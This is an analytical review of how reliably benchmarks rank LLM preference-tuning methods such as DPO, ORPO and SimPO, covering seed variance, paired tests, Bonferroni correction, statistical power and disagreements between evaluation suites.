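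Suppose that model A answers 700 questions correctly and model B answers 660, so A leads by 3.0 points. If the models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be 1.95 points and the interval would run from −0.8 to 6.8, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

But the models took the same test, so one can compare them question by question. Say both are right on 550 questions, only A is right on 150 and only B on 110. Writing $b$ and $c$ for the last two numbers, the standard error of the paired difference is:

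$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{1319}\sqrt{260 - \frac{40^2}{1319}} \approx 1.2 \text{ points}$$

The interval now runs from 0.6 to 5.4, so A's lead is statistically significant. The paired comparison is more precise because it removes the variation from questions that are easy for both models or hard for both. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance, but it is only possible if someone saved the score for every question.

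With the same figures, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is about 2.8 standard errors, or 3.4 points. The test has an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. In a similar example, Miller finds that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

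All of this assumes the questions are independent. When several questions concern one passage, a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On the reading test DROP, allowing for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If many of BBQ's stories are variations on the same template, the margin of error for SOS-Bench's safety group is also too small.

Miller's formulas treat both models as fixed. A significant result therefore shows that checkpoint A is better than checkpoint B at this kind of question, but training both models again with the same recipes might reverse the order.

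### How much scores change after retraining

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured how much scores vary between training runs by repeating one fine-tuning recipe and changing only the seed, which set the data order and LoRA's starting weights. The benchmark stayed the same and decoding was greedy. This variation was about twice the error bar that researchers usually quote, which accounts only for the choice of test questions.

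This can be enough to change the winner. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examined 34 metrics for sparse autoencoders, tools for finding interpretable features inside a model, by comparing several similar variants, each trained with three seeds. Only 9 metrics ranked the same variant first with all three seeds, and another 9 ranked a different variant first with each seed. For a set of variants that differed more, one seed was generally enough. Variants of DPO are probably closer to the case of the similar variants.

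Repeating a whole training run is expensive, especially in pretraining. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) pretrained ten models that differed only in their seed. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a cheaper way to measure noise. They pretrained 20 models with a billion parameters each, half with different starting weights and half with different data orders. The more a benchmark's scores varied between these runs, the more they tended to vary between the last few checkpoints of a single run ($R^2$ of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Developers who pretrain a model can therefore estimate the noise from checkpoints they already have. This may not work for post-training runs as short as Li's, in which all the checkpoints were trained on nearly the same data.

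### Reasoning gains that disappeared

When a model samples its answers instead of using greedy decoding, a single checkpoint's score also varies by chance. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models with 20 sampling seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The variation was largest on small tests such as AIME'24, which has 30 problems.

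They then retested published models with ten seeds each. The models in this table all started from DeepSeek's R1-Distill and went through further reinforcement learning:

| Model | AIME'24, mean of ten runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting point) | 28.7% | 4.8 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 6.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 7.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 4.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 6.6 |

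The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. With standard deviations like these, Open-RS1 would beat the model it was trained from by more than 10 points in about one in ten single-run comparisons, even if the two were equally good. The retest confirmed DeepScaleR's gain and large gains from SFT on worked reasoning.

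These seeds changed only the sampled answers. Each method had just one checkpoint, so even DeepScaleR's gain might partly reflect a lucky training run. Li's GSM8K tests use greedy decoding, which avoids sampling noise. Miller advises against switching to greedy decoding just to avoid this noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more from question to question.

### OXRL's sweep of 20 methods

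Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with DPO and 19 related methods, using five seeds per method for 100 runs in total, and tested them on GSM8K. Most of the methods make one change to DPO's loss. According to oxRL's project page, DPOP prevents the probability of the preferred answer from falling, CDPO allows for mislabelled pairs, and AlphaPO generalises SimPO.

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
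|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.0134 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.0189 |
| SPPO | 52.60 | 1.45 | +2.84 | 0.0521 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.0614 |
| CalDPO | 52.16 | 1.58 | +2.40 | 0.0934 |
| CPO | 51.43 | 1.57 | +1.67 | 0.2187 |
| GPO | 50.98 | 2.41 | +1.21 | 0.4370 |
| RobustDPO | 50.89 | 2.13 | +1.12 | 0.4442 |
| CDPO | 50.72 | 1.89 | +0.96 | 0.4916 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.6211 |
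| Hinge | 49.87 | 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.9449 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
| ODPO | 48.37 | 3.20 | −1.39 | 0.4525 |
| APO | 48.07 | 2.73 | −1.70 | 0.3175 |
| EXO | 47.52 | 2.92 | −2.24 | 0.2145 |
| FocalPO | 47.04 | 3.27 | −2.73 | 0.1686 |
| RDPO | 46.79 | 2.47 | −2.97 | 0.0835 |
| BetaDPO | 45.75 | 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.1145 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.0204 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

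The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were really equally good. Li calculated it with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two means by its standard error and allows the two methods to have different standard deviations. For ORPO and DPO:

$$t = \frac{4.12}{\sqrt{0.60^2/5 + 2.27^2/5}} = \frac{4.12}{1.05} = 3.9$$

With so few runs, a $t$ of 3.9 gives a p-value of 0.013. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Li uses a much stricter one.

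### Nineteen comparisons at once

At a threshold of 0.05, a test gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no real difference. Across 19 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/19, or 0.0026. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below.

Only SimPO passes at 0.0026, and it is significantly worse than DPO, at least with the low β that Li used. ORPO, DPOP and AlphaPO would have passed at 0.05. ORPO would have needed a lead of about 6.3 points to pass at 0.0026. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a less strict alternative that limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results, also leaves only SimPO when applied to Li's p-values.

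A researcher who had planned from the start to compare only ORPO with DPO could fairly have used a significance threshold of 0.05. But picking ORPO because it came first among 19 methods and then testing it at 0.05 would ignore the other 18 chances of a lucky result. The winner's lead is also probably overestimated, because lucky runs make a method more likely to come first.

All 19 comparisons depend on the same five DPO runs. DPO's average has a standard error of 1.0 point, and if those runs happened to be poor, every other method would look better than it is. Adding just 17 DPO runs, for a total of 22, would have reduced the standard error of a typical comparison by about a fifth.

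### The smallest difference five runs can detect

Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect differences of 1 point or more. Power is the probability of finding a difference that really exists. The smallest difference that a comparison can detect with a given power is roughly:

$$\delta \approx (t_{\alpha/2} + t_{\beta'})\, s\, \sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $k$ the number of runs per method. The value $t_{\alpha/2}$ comes from the significance threshold and $t_{\beta'}$ from the desired power ($\beta'$ is the risk of missing a real difference and has nothing to do with DPO's $\beta$). The median standard deviation in the table is 2.2 points. With five runs per method, a threshold of 0.0026 and 80% power:

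$$\delta \approx (4.30 + 0.89) \times 2.2 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}} \approx 7.2 \text{ points}$$

A more exact calculation gives about 7.5. Without the Bonferroni correction, the detectable difference would still be 4.4 points. If a method were really 1 point better than DPO, this design would have about a 1% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take around 145 runs per method, or 2,900 in all, which would cost about $5,000 at Li's price.

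Li also expresses the claim as a Cohen's $d$ of 0.8, or 0.8 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 2.2, that is 1.8 points, not 1. Detecting a difference that large would take 26 runs per method, even without a correction for multiple comparisons.

A longer test would have helped only a little. Even if every answer were a coin flip, chance would make scores on 1,319 questions vary with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Sampling noise of that size accounts for at most 40% of the variance Li observed, so most of the variance must come from real differences between checkpoints, assuming the evaluations were repeatable.

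### What "none of 20" establishes

The sweep is too imprecise to support Li's conclusion that changes to the loss function have an effect of about 1 point and that developers can safely use ordinary DPO. The 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead runs from 1.3 to 6.9 points, and widening it to allow for 19 comparisons gives −2 to 10, so ORPO could be anywhere from slightly worse than DPO to far better.

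Li further argues that tuning is unlikely to change the conclusion, because no method won significantly even though the top one had a $d$ of 2.48. But that is a very large effect, and its lack of significance suggests that the study had too few runs, not that the methods are equally good.

Showing that two methods are practically the same requires an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, such as 2 points. The methods count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between −2 and +2. Hinge has the average closest to DPO's, 0.11 points higher, but the interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to 2.9. No method in the sweep would pass with a margin smaller than 2.9 points. Showing equivalence with a margin of 1 point would take about 83 runs per method, even if the two methods were exactly equal.

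The table also contains evidence that the methods differ, even without SimPO and AlphaPO, the two worst. If the other 18 were equally good, their averages should have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, given how much individual runs vary. The actual standard deviation is 2.4. An analysis of variance, which compares these two quantities, gives an $F$ ratio of 5.1, which would arise by chance in far fewer than one in a thousand such studies. So some of these loss functions are probably better than others on this task, although five runs aren't enough to say which ones beat DPO.

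The sweep makes a very large advantage over DPO unlikely, since a method 8 points better would probably have passed the test. It also shows that changing the loss can do serious harm at fixed settings.

### Identical losses but different scores

The seed fault may explain why 12 of the 20 methods had the same final training loss with all five seeds, but it does not explain the standard deviations of their scores in the table. DPO's scores have a standard deviation of 2.27 points in the sweep, although they were identical in the original main comparison.

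Differences between computers could explain some of this. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the same model's score on AIME'24 varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters. But 8 points on that test is two or three problems, while 2.27 points on GSM8K is 30 problems. Li's original evaluations also almost always gave repeated checkpoints the same score, so evaluation alone seems unlikely to have produced such a spread.

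A simpler explanation is that the losses and the scores come from different runs, with the losses recorded before Li fixed the fault and the scores after. SimPO's average in the sweep, 38.2%, is close to the 38.7% from the corrected runs and far from the original 43.4%. This is only suggestive, because SimPO may be one of the eight methods whose losses did vary.

If the scores do come from corrected runs, the Welch tests are valid. If they come from five evaluations of one model, the standard deviations measure only evaluation noise, and the p-values don't indicate whether the differences would persist after retraining. SimPO's deficit would remain in either case, since its best corrected run in the main comparison scored 7 points below DPO's worst.

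### Getting a clearer answer

Some tests separate models better than others. Heineman and colleagues measure this with a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{(\text{best score} - \text{worst score})\,/\,\text{mean score of the models}}{\text{standard deviation over the last checkpoints}\,/\,\text{mean score of those checkpoints}}$$

The numerator is the spread in scores between different models, and the denominator is the variation in one model's score near the end of its training. For pretrained models with a billion parameters, the ratio was 27.9 on the trivia test TriviaQA but only 1.2 on GSM8K. Ranking even smaller models on GSM8K predicted the order of these models in only 46% of pairs, slightly worse than guessing. Models this small can solve hardly any GSM8K problems, so the test should work better for Li's models, which score around 50%.

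More items don't always raise the ratio. Sixteen of the 57 subjects in MMLU had a higher ratio than the whole test, perhaps because some of the other subjects contain many labelling errors. Replacing right-or-wrong marks with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer also raised the ratio, to 7.0 on GSM8K. But in a comparison of post-training methods, that measure would unfairly favour SFT, which directly raises the probability of worked solutions even if the model solves no more problems.

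For OXRL, the cheapest improvement would be a second round of training. Li could treat the sweep as a search for candidates and retrain only ORPO and DPO with new seeds. With a single planned comparison, the significance threshold would return to 0.05. If ORPO's true lead is 2.5 points, a figure that allows for some luck in the first round, 13 new runs of each method would have about an 80% chance of detecting it and would cost less than $50.

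## What the suites have found about post-training

OXRL's sweep had too few runs to rank 20 methods, and most other suites run each method only once. A finding is therefore easier to trust when several teams reach it with different models, data and tests.

### Larger and more varied SFT datasets

Feuer and colleagues compared versions of Llama-3-8B made by applying SFT to the same pretrained model with public datasets of different sizes. Scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety all rose as the datasets grew, with instruction following rising most. Only the judged score on Arena-Hard-Auto did not follow this pattern. Adding a set of Mistral-7B models weakened the correlations on all four measures but did not change the trends.

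Feuer and colleagues conclude that the number of examples and the variety of prompts predict a model's scores better than the way the data was collected. This seems to contradict LIMA, a 2023 paper that argued for small SFT datasets under the slogan "less is more", but the two results may be compatible. Feuer and colleagues list LIMA among the papers that relied only on preference comparisons, and their own trend does not hold on a preference benchmark.

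The design has a weakness, which is that dataset size never varied on its own. Public datasets also differ in who or what wrote the answers, which subjects they cover and how carefully someone filtered them. Three of the SFT models show how much this matters:

| SFT dataset | Examples | Knowledge | Instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 200,000 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
| Tulu mixture | 330,000 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 |
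| Magpie | 450,000 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 |

Magpie is the largest of the three but has the lowest scores for instructions and safety. The overall trend may still be real, but a developer can't assume that a larger dataset will beat a smaller one from another source.

Larger datasets also meant more weight updates, because the team trained its own Llama models for two passes through the data or 10,000 steps, whichever came first. Some of the gain could come from those extra updates. Training on random subsets of one dataset, for the same number of steps each time, would separate the effect of dataset size from that of longer training.

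Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of training data within one dataset, UltraChat, and their models reached 95% of their full-dataset scores with only 5–10% of the data. But the study relied mainly on judged win rates, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect of data size on knowledge or safety.

### Generalists and specialists

Feuer and colleagues tested the effect of prompt variety by comparing two general-purpose models with six trained on narrower datasets. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

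| Model or dataset | Examples | Coding | Maths | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct (general) | 3,000,000 | 18.3 ± 6.9 | 13.8 ± 2.1 | 39.0 ± 1.6 |
| Bagel (general) | 4,000,000 | 18.6 ± 6.9 | 10.7 ± 1.7 | 39.2 ± 1.6 |
| Numina-CoT | 860,000 | 5.3 ± 3.7 | 13.0 ± 2.0 | 29.2 ± 1.4 |
| Replete Coder | 2,830,000 | 5.3 ± 3.7 | 7.3 ± 1.3 | 35.4 ± 1.5 |
| FLAN | 1,875,000 | 4.0 ± 3.1 | 7.5 ± 1.3 | 34.1 ± 1.5 |
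| Tulu-Human | 106,000 | 1.0 ± 1.3 | 3.5 ± 0.9 | 35.2 ± 1.5 |
| MetaMath | 400,000 | 12.6 ± 5.6 | 3.3 ± 0.9 | 32.2 ± 1.4 |
| Code Llama 3 | 800,000 | 9.3 ± 5.1 | 3.7 ± 0.9 | 27.1 ± 1.4 |

A generalist model came first in every column. This is the basis for the claim that general training beats specialist training even in the specialist's own field. The claim holds well for coding and language tasks but is too strong for maths, where a model trained on Numina-CoT, a dataset of worked solutions, scored higher than Bagel and within the margin of error of Llama 3 Instruct. It was trained on less than a third as much data as either of them, though it was poor at everything else.

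The generalists also had far more data than most specialists, so the effects of variety and size are hard to separate here too. The most useful comparison is between Llama 3 Instruct and Replete Coder, which were trained on nearly the same number of examples. Llama 3 Instruct, the generalist, led by 13 points in coding, the specialist's own subject. But it is Meta's finished assistant, and the team lists Bagel as having gone through preference optimisation as well as SFT. The generalists' lead may therefore come partly from better data or an extra stage of training.

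The results for MetaMath look suspicious, because this dataset of maths problems produced the lowest maths score in the table and the highest coding score of any specialist. The margins of error are wide enough for the coding result to be luck, but not the maths result. The model may have learned to format its answers in a way the tests couldn't parse. Feuer and colleagues found that such details can change scores a great deal. On LiveBench, the same WizardLM model scored 22.8 with its intended chat template and 12.5 with another.

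### What DPO added and what it cost

Feuer and colleagues then applied DPO to the three SFT models from the first table, each time with about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. These are the changes in score:

| SFT dataset | Knowledge | Instructions | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu mixture | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

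The judge's scores rose much more than any others, perhaps partly because the judge favors certain styles. Knowledge scores fell every time. A loss of 1.8 points equals about 400 of the 22,550 knowledge questions, if every question counts equally.

According to the paper, preference optimisation improves instruction following and safety, but the losses in world knowledge are larger than these gains. The table only partly supports this. Magpie's safety gain of 5.0 points is larger than any of the knowledge losses and is the clearest result statistically. The margin of error for a change in score is about 0.4 points for safety, 0.7 for knowledge and 5 for instruction following. None of the changes in instruction following is distinguishable from zero, and UltraChat's model scored lower on it after preference optimisation. UltraChat's safety gain is also doubtful, because the paper gives another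 value for that DPO model that would make the change a loss of 1.1 points.

The knowledge loss appeared with all three SFT datasets, but only the Magpie model had a large gain in safety. That model started with the lowest safety score of the three, and DPO only brought it close to the others. Training on UltraFeedback's pairs may produce a level of caution that the other two models already had.

A developer who relied on the judge would choose the wrong model by SOS-Bench's standard. Magpie with DPO had the highest Arena-Hard-Auto score of the six models, at 40.8, and the Tulu model with SFT alone had the lowest, at 4.3. Yet the Tulu model beat the Magpie model by 3.7 points on knowledge, 5.3 on instructions and 1.7 on safety. Each lead exceeds its margin of error, though only just for instructions, so the Tulu model counts as "better aligned" under Feuer and colleagues' definition. Users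 might still prefer the Magpie model's answers, but the definition doesn't take that preference into account.

### A claim that changed before publication

The abstract of the SOS-Bench preprint, titled *Style over Substance*, states that the SFT stage, "and not the PO stage, has the greatest impact on alignment", where PO stands for preference optimisation. The published abstract makes the weaker claim that SFT has a large impact. Both versions name the amount of data and the variety of prompts as the driving factors.

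The weaker wording is easier to defend. The choice among the three SFT datasets changed knowledge scores by up to 2.3 points, instruction-following scores by up to 7.2 and safety scores by up to 6.7. Adding DPO changed them by at most 1.8, 2.0 and 5.0. The SFT datasets differed in size, source and style, but the DPO stage always used the same preference dataset, so these results support the preprint's claim less than they seem to. DPO might have had a larger effect if the team had varied the preference data as widely. Feuer and colleagues leave that experiment to future work and expect the choice of preference data to matter if it brings in more data.

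Whether adding DPO matters more than the choice of SFT dataset also depends on what counts as alignment. On Arena-Hard-Auto, the largest effect of adding DPO was 22.8 points, compared with 13.7 points for the largest gap between SFT datasets.

### The knowledge loss in another suite

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi and colleagues trained Mistral models with DPO, KTO, IPO and CPO, a method that drops DPO's reference model and adds an SFT term. Their SFT data came from UltraChat and their preference data from UltraFeedback, and they tested the models on 13 benchmarks. The table gives the MMLU scores for each of the three starting points:

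| Starting point | SFT for comparison | DPO | KTO | IPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model after SFT | 60.92 | 59.88 | 59.53 | 59.87 | 59.14 |
| Pretrained model | 60.92 | 63.14 | 62.31 | 62.44 | 62.61 |
| Finished assistant | 61.03 | 61.61 | 61.72 | 60.72 | 60.46 |

Preference optimisation after SFT lowered MMLU scores by 1.0 to 1.8 points, the same range as in SOS-Bench. The two studies used different pretrained models and different knowledge tests, so their agreement is good evidence that the loss is real. Because MMLU has about 14,000 questions, chance alone would not usually produce losses as large as those for KTO and CPO, while those for DPO and IPO are borderline.

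But the studies use the same two datasets, UltraChat and UltraFeedback. The loss could come from UltraFeedback's pairs, which reward good conversation and have little to do with exam knowledge. A dataset with more factual comparisons might avoid it. The method probably matters too. In SOS-Bench's comparison of methods on the UltraChat model, ORPO scored 0.4 points higher on knowledge than SFT alone, while the other four methods scored lower.

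SFT is another possible cause. In the second row of the table, models that skipped SFT scored higher on MMLU than the SFT model, whichever preference method they used. Either preference optimisation raised their scores, or SFT on UltraChat lowered the SFT model's score. The pretrained model's score would settle the question, but the table doesn't include it. If SFT lowered the score, a developer who wants to preserve knowledge should examine both SFT and preference optimisation.

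With the finished assistant, two methods scored slightly above the SFT comparison and two slightly below, so preference optimisation does not always cause a knowledge loss. The loss may also depend on model size. Feuer and colleagues note that Bai and colleagues found a similar loss in 2022 but reported it only for small models. Both suites used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their results do not show whether much larger models lose knowledge.

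### Truthfulness, maths and a missing baseline

Starting from the finished assistant, KTO and IPO each scored 66.97 on TruthfulQA, 17.5 points above the SFT comparison, and DPO scored 68.22. *Insights into Alignment* reports that using an instruction-tuned model improves truthfulness. But the comparison model was the same assistant after further SFT on UltraChat, and the results again omit the untouched assistant. If the extra SFT made the assistant less truthful, the other methods would appear to improve it even if they changed nothing. This is worth checking because the TruthfulQA gap is much larger than the change the same methods made to the average over seven reasoning tests, which was less than 1.5 points.

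The abstract also says that preference methods improve mathematical problem-solving. With the finished assistant, KTO, IPO and CPO scored less than a point above the SFT comparison on GSM8K, well within the margin of error, and DPO scored 4.1 points below it. Among Meng and colleagues' Mistral models, KTO scored well above the SFT model on GSM8K and DPO again scored below it. Both studies trained on UltraFeedback, so DPO may perform differently when trained on maths data.

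KTO led on several of Saeidi and colleagues' tests, including the average for reasoning. But it came last of the four methods on MMLU when training skipped SFT, and IPO beat it on MT-Bench with the finished assistant, by 7.60 to 7.51 out of 10. Saeidi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that KTO consistently outperforms the other methods.

They also varied the amount of preference data. On MT-Bench, every method did best with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, out of 63,000 available. This is the reverse of SOS-Bench's result for SFT data. The two training stages may really differ, since a model can pick up a style of conversation from a small number of pairs but needs many examples to learn a wide range of tasks. The scoring also matters, because a judge scores MT-Bench, whereas the SOS-Bench trend appeared on tests with known answers.

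### Five axes and unfamiliar prompts

Janiak and colleagues started from a LLaMA-7B model after SFT and trained it with each method on a mixture of ordinary instructions and safety preferences. The table shows results on unfamiliar prompts, with answers sampled at temperature 1.0. The first four columns run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column is the share of harmful requests the model complied with.

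| Method | Factuality | Conciseness | Proactivity | Diversity | Harmful requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.605 | 0.487 | 0.099 | 0.536 | 58.1% |
| PPO | 0.589 | 0.561 | 0.461 | 0.536 | 17.9% |
| DPO | 0.662 | 0.256 | 0.632 | 0.522 | 11.0% |
| KTO | 0.669 | 0.319 | 0.368 | 0.500 | 28.6% |
| ORPO | 0.621 | 0.441 | 0.227 | 0.559 | 41.6% |

DPO was the safest method here and the most likely to offer a constructive alternative when it refused, but its answers were the least concise. PPO gave more concise answers than the SFT model and offered alternatives more often when it refused, so longer answers can't explain its more helpful refusals. Overall diversity scores hardly differed, although one of their three component measures, which compares the meaning of answers, fell for most methods.

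The gain in factuality for DPO and KTO may be compatible with the loss of knowledge in the other suites, because the suites measure different things. SOS-Bench and MMLU check whether a model gets an exam question right, whereas Janiak and colleagues ask a judge whether an answer is at least as accurate and complete as a reference. A longer answer can include more of what the reference contains, so a model could lose some knowledge and still give fuller answers about what it knows. This is consistent with the scores for DPO and KTO, which were the lowest for conciseness and the highest for factuality.

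The conciseness figures are uncertain. People agreed with the judge on conciseness only 63% of the time, compared with 98% on safety. The paper also reports PPO's conciseness inconsistently at temperature 0.1, where one table gives 0.584 on these prompts and another implies 0.171. The claim that PPO best balances conciseness and proactivity is therefore better supported at temperature 1.0, where the tables are consistent.

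Safety improved far more than in SOS-Bench, and the data probably explains most of the difference. The SFT model had seen no safety examples, and the preference stage added nearly 11,000, whereas UltraFeedback has no such focus on safety. Janiak and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of adding safety preferences, so the improvement over SFT reflects both the new data and the method. The comparison between the four methods is fairer because all four used the same data, but the team tuned only PPO's penalty for drift.

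Models trained with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO differed mostly on prompts unlike those in training. On familiar prompts, they accepted between 1.5% and 8.5% of harmful requests. On DataAdvisor, an unfamiliar set, those trained with PPO and DPO accepted about 2%, those with KTO 34% and those with ORPO 46%.

The combined safety score weights its three parts equally, which makes the weaker models look better than they are. The SFT model accepted 91% of the harmful requests in DataAdvisor and still scored 0.388 out of 1, nearly all of it from answering harmless requests. Few of these models refused the harmless requests, which were mostly ordinary instructions that even an overcautious model would be unlikely to refuse.

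The team repeated part of the experiment with Qwen2, leaving out PPO. On the prompts used for the table above, the model trained with KTO accepted 17% of harmful requests, compared with 42% for DPO and 48% for ORPO. The order of DPO and KTO was reversed from the first model, although Janiak and colleagues describe the methods' trade-offs as consistent across the two models.

### Training data compared with method in 2026

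Two suites from 2026 compare preference methods directly. Li's is the larger, but it tests mainly school maths. In the other, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested summaries, helpful answers and safety. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on one kind of prompt and tested them on another. For the summary task, they used human preferences about Reddit posts for training and news articles for testing.

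The researchers varied the data as well as the method. In some runs, they used news articles in the SFT stage. In others, a larger model wrote new summaries of the articles, and training treated these as preferred to the original human-written ones. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano, the judge, preferred the Llama model's news summary to the original:

| Training data | SFT only | DPO | KTO | ORPO | GRPO |
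|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit in every stage | 36.1% | 38.3% | 51.1% | 35.3% | 58.8% |
| Reddit and news for SFT, Reddit preferences | 57.3% | 68.5% | 55.4% | 57.0% | 60.7% |
| News for SFT, Reddit preferences | 54.9% | 56.8% | 56.4% | 57.1% | 63.1% |
| Machine-written news summaries | 83.4% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 82.4% | 80.2% |

The SFT column shows results for models trained without a preference stage. For every method except GRPO, changing the data moved the win rate by more than 30 points. The choice of method mattered most when all the data came from Reddit, where GRPO led ORPO by 23.5 points, and least with machine-written summaries, where all five results were within 5 points of each other. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that how a developer adapts a model to a new domain often matters more than the preference method.

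The bottom row probably exaggerates the benefit of machine-written data. Training taught the models to prefer another model's summaries to human-written ones, and a language model then judged their output against human-written summaries. That judge may have favored the same features as the model that wrote the training summaries. The machine-written data also made outputs much less varied, which a win rate doesn't measure. The second and third rows largely avoid the judging problem. They still show gains over Reddit data alone of about 18 to 30 points for SFT, DPO and ORPO, but only about 2 to 5 for KTO and GRPO.

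### Agreement between the suites

The most widely supported finding is that training data and the starting model affect results. It appears in SOS-Bench for SFT datasets and in Karouzos and colleagues' study for data from the test domain. In *Insights into Alignment*, skipping SFT changed DPO's MMLU score by 3.3 points, while the four methods never differed by more than 1.3 points when they started from the same model. The size of the effect depends on how different the datasets are, so these studies don't prove that the choice of method is unimportant, but they do show that a method's lead is hard to interpret unless the data and starting model are the same.

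All the suites also found that no preference method was best on every test. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because with many tests and small differences between methods, chance alone would keep most methods from coming first on all of them.

Two teams have found evidence of the knowledge loss, but only for preference optimisation after SFT with UltraFeedback. Only Feuer and colleagues have reported that larger SFT datasets help and that generalists outperform specialists, and only Janiak and colleagues have reported that PPO balances conciseness and proactivity.

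The suites disagree on KTO. It came out ahead in *Insights into Alignment*, but Spangher and colleagues found it well behind DPO. The safety results for ORPO are also mixed. It had the lowest safety score of the five preference methods on SOS-Bench, and Janiak and colleagues found it the least safe of their methods with both LLaMA and Qwen2. They suggest that the SFT term in its loss is responsible. But when Karouzos and colleagues trained models on cybercrime prompts and tested them on prompts about violence, ORPO was about 20 points less safe than KTO with OLMo and about 12 points safer with Llama.

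## When a ranking fails to carry over

Teams that compare DPO, KTO and ORPO often rank them differently, but they also use different models, data and settings, so it is hard to tell why the rankings differ. Li's OXRL study kept most of these fixed and varied model size, and the ranking still changed. Among the offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset, SimPO came last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion.

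### Eight methods at four sizes

Li trained four sizes of the Qwen 2.5 assistant on GSM8K's training problems and tested them on its 1,319 test questions. Three of the eight methods, SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO, are versions of GRPO and so work online, on fresh samples. The table gives accuracy under strict matching, in percent:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
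| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO (online) | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
| GSPO (online) | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
| CISPO (online) | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |

The ranking of the five offline methods at 7B nearly reverses their ranking at 1.5B, with a rank correlation of −0.9. IPO and KTO are the only pair that stays in the same order. SFT added 23 points to the smaller model and less than 1 point to the larger one.

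The columns are not fully comparable. Li gave the 0.5B models no worked examples in the prompt but gave the 1.5B and 7B models eight. The dip at 3B comes mostly from the starting model's trouble with the answer format.

Li tested only five of the eight methods at 7B, where SimPO came first. SGRPO, the best method at 1.5B, was not among them. Each online run needs two GPUs, and Li did none above 1.5B. SGRPO trailed SFT by 1.5 points at 0.5B but led it by 3.6 points at 1.5B. Li suggests that the 1.5B model solves enough problems to learn from its own correct answers. If so, SGRPO might do better still at 7B.

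### How much of the reversal is firm

SimPO's lead over SFT at 7B is 9.4 points, or 124 questions, far more than the choice of test questions could explain. Its lead over DPO is only 2.0 points, or 26 questions. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of questions, the margin of error for that difference would be 2.7 points. In a paired comparison, the lead would be significant only if the models disagreed on fewer than about 176 questions, but Li does not report how many they disagreed on. Neither calculation accounts for the effect of data order, because Li did not retrain the 7B models after fixing the seed fault.

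The rule for extracting answers matters even more. Under flexible extraction, SimPO's lead over SFT at 7B falls to 0.7 points, and DPO comes first. The comparison between DPO and SFT holds up much better:

| DPO's lead over SFT (points) | Strict matching | Flexible extraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, original runs | −3.5 | −5.8 |
| 7B | +7.4 | +4.7 |

The most reliable part of the result is that SFT beat DPO at 1.5B but lost to it at 7B, whichever rule one uses.

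Its cause is less clear, because several things changed along with size. The larger model already solved three-quarters of the problems, so it may have had little left to learn from imitating GSM8K's short worked solutions. The preference pairs, by contrast, came from the model's own answers. If each model generated its own pairs, as Li's description suggests, the 7B model had better preference data. Li's unusually low β may also do SimPO less harm at 7B.

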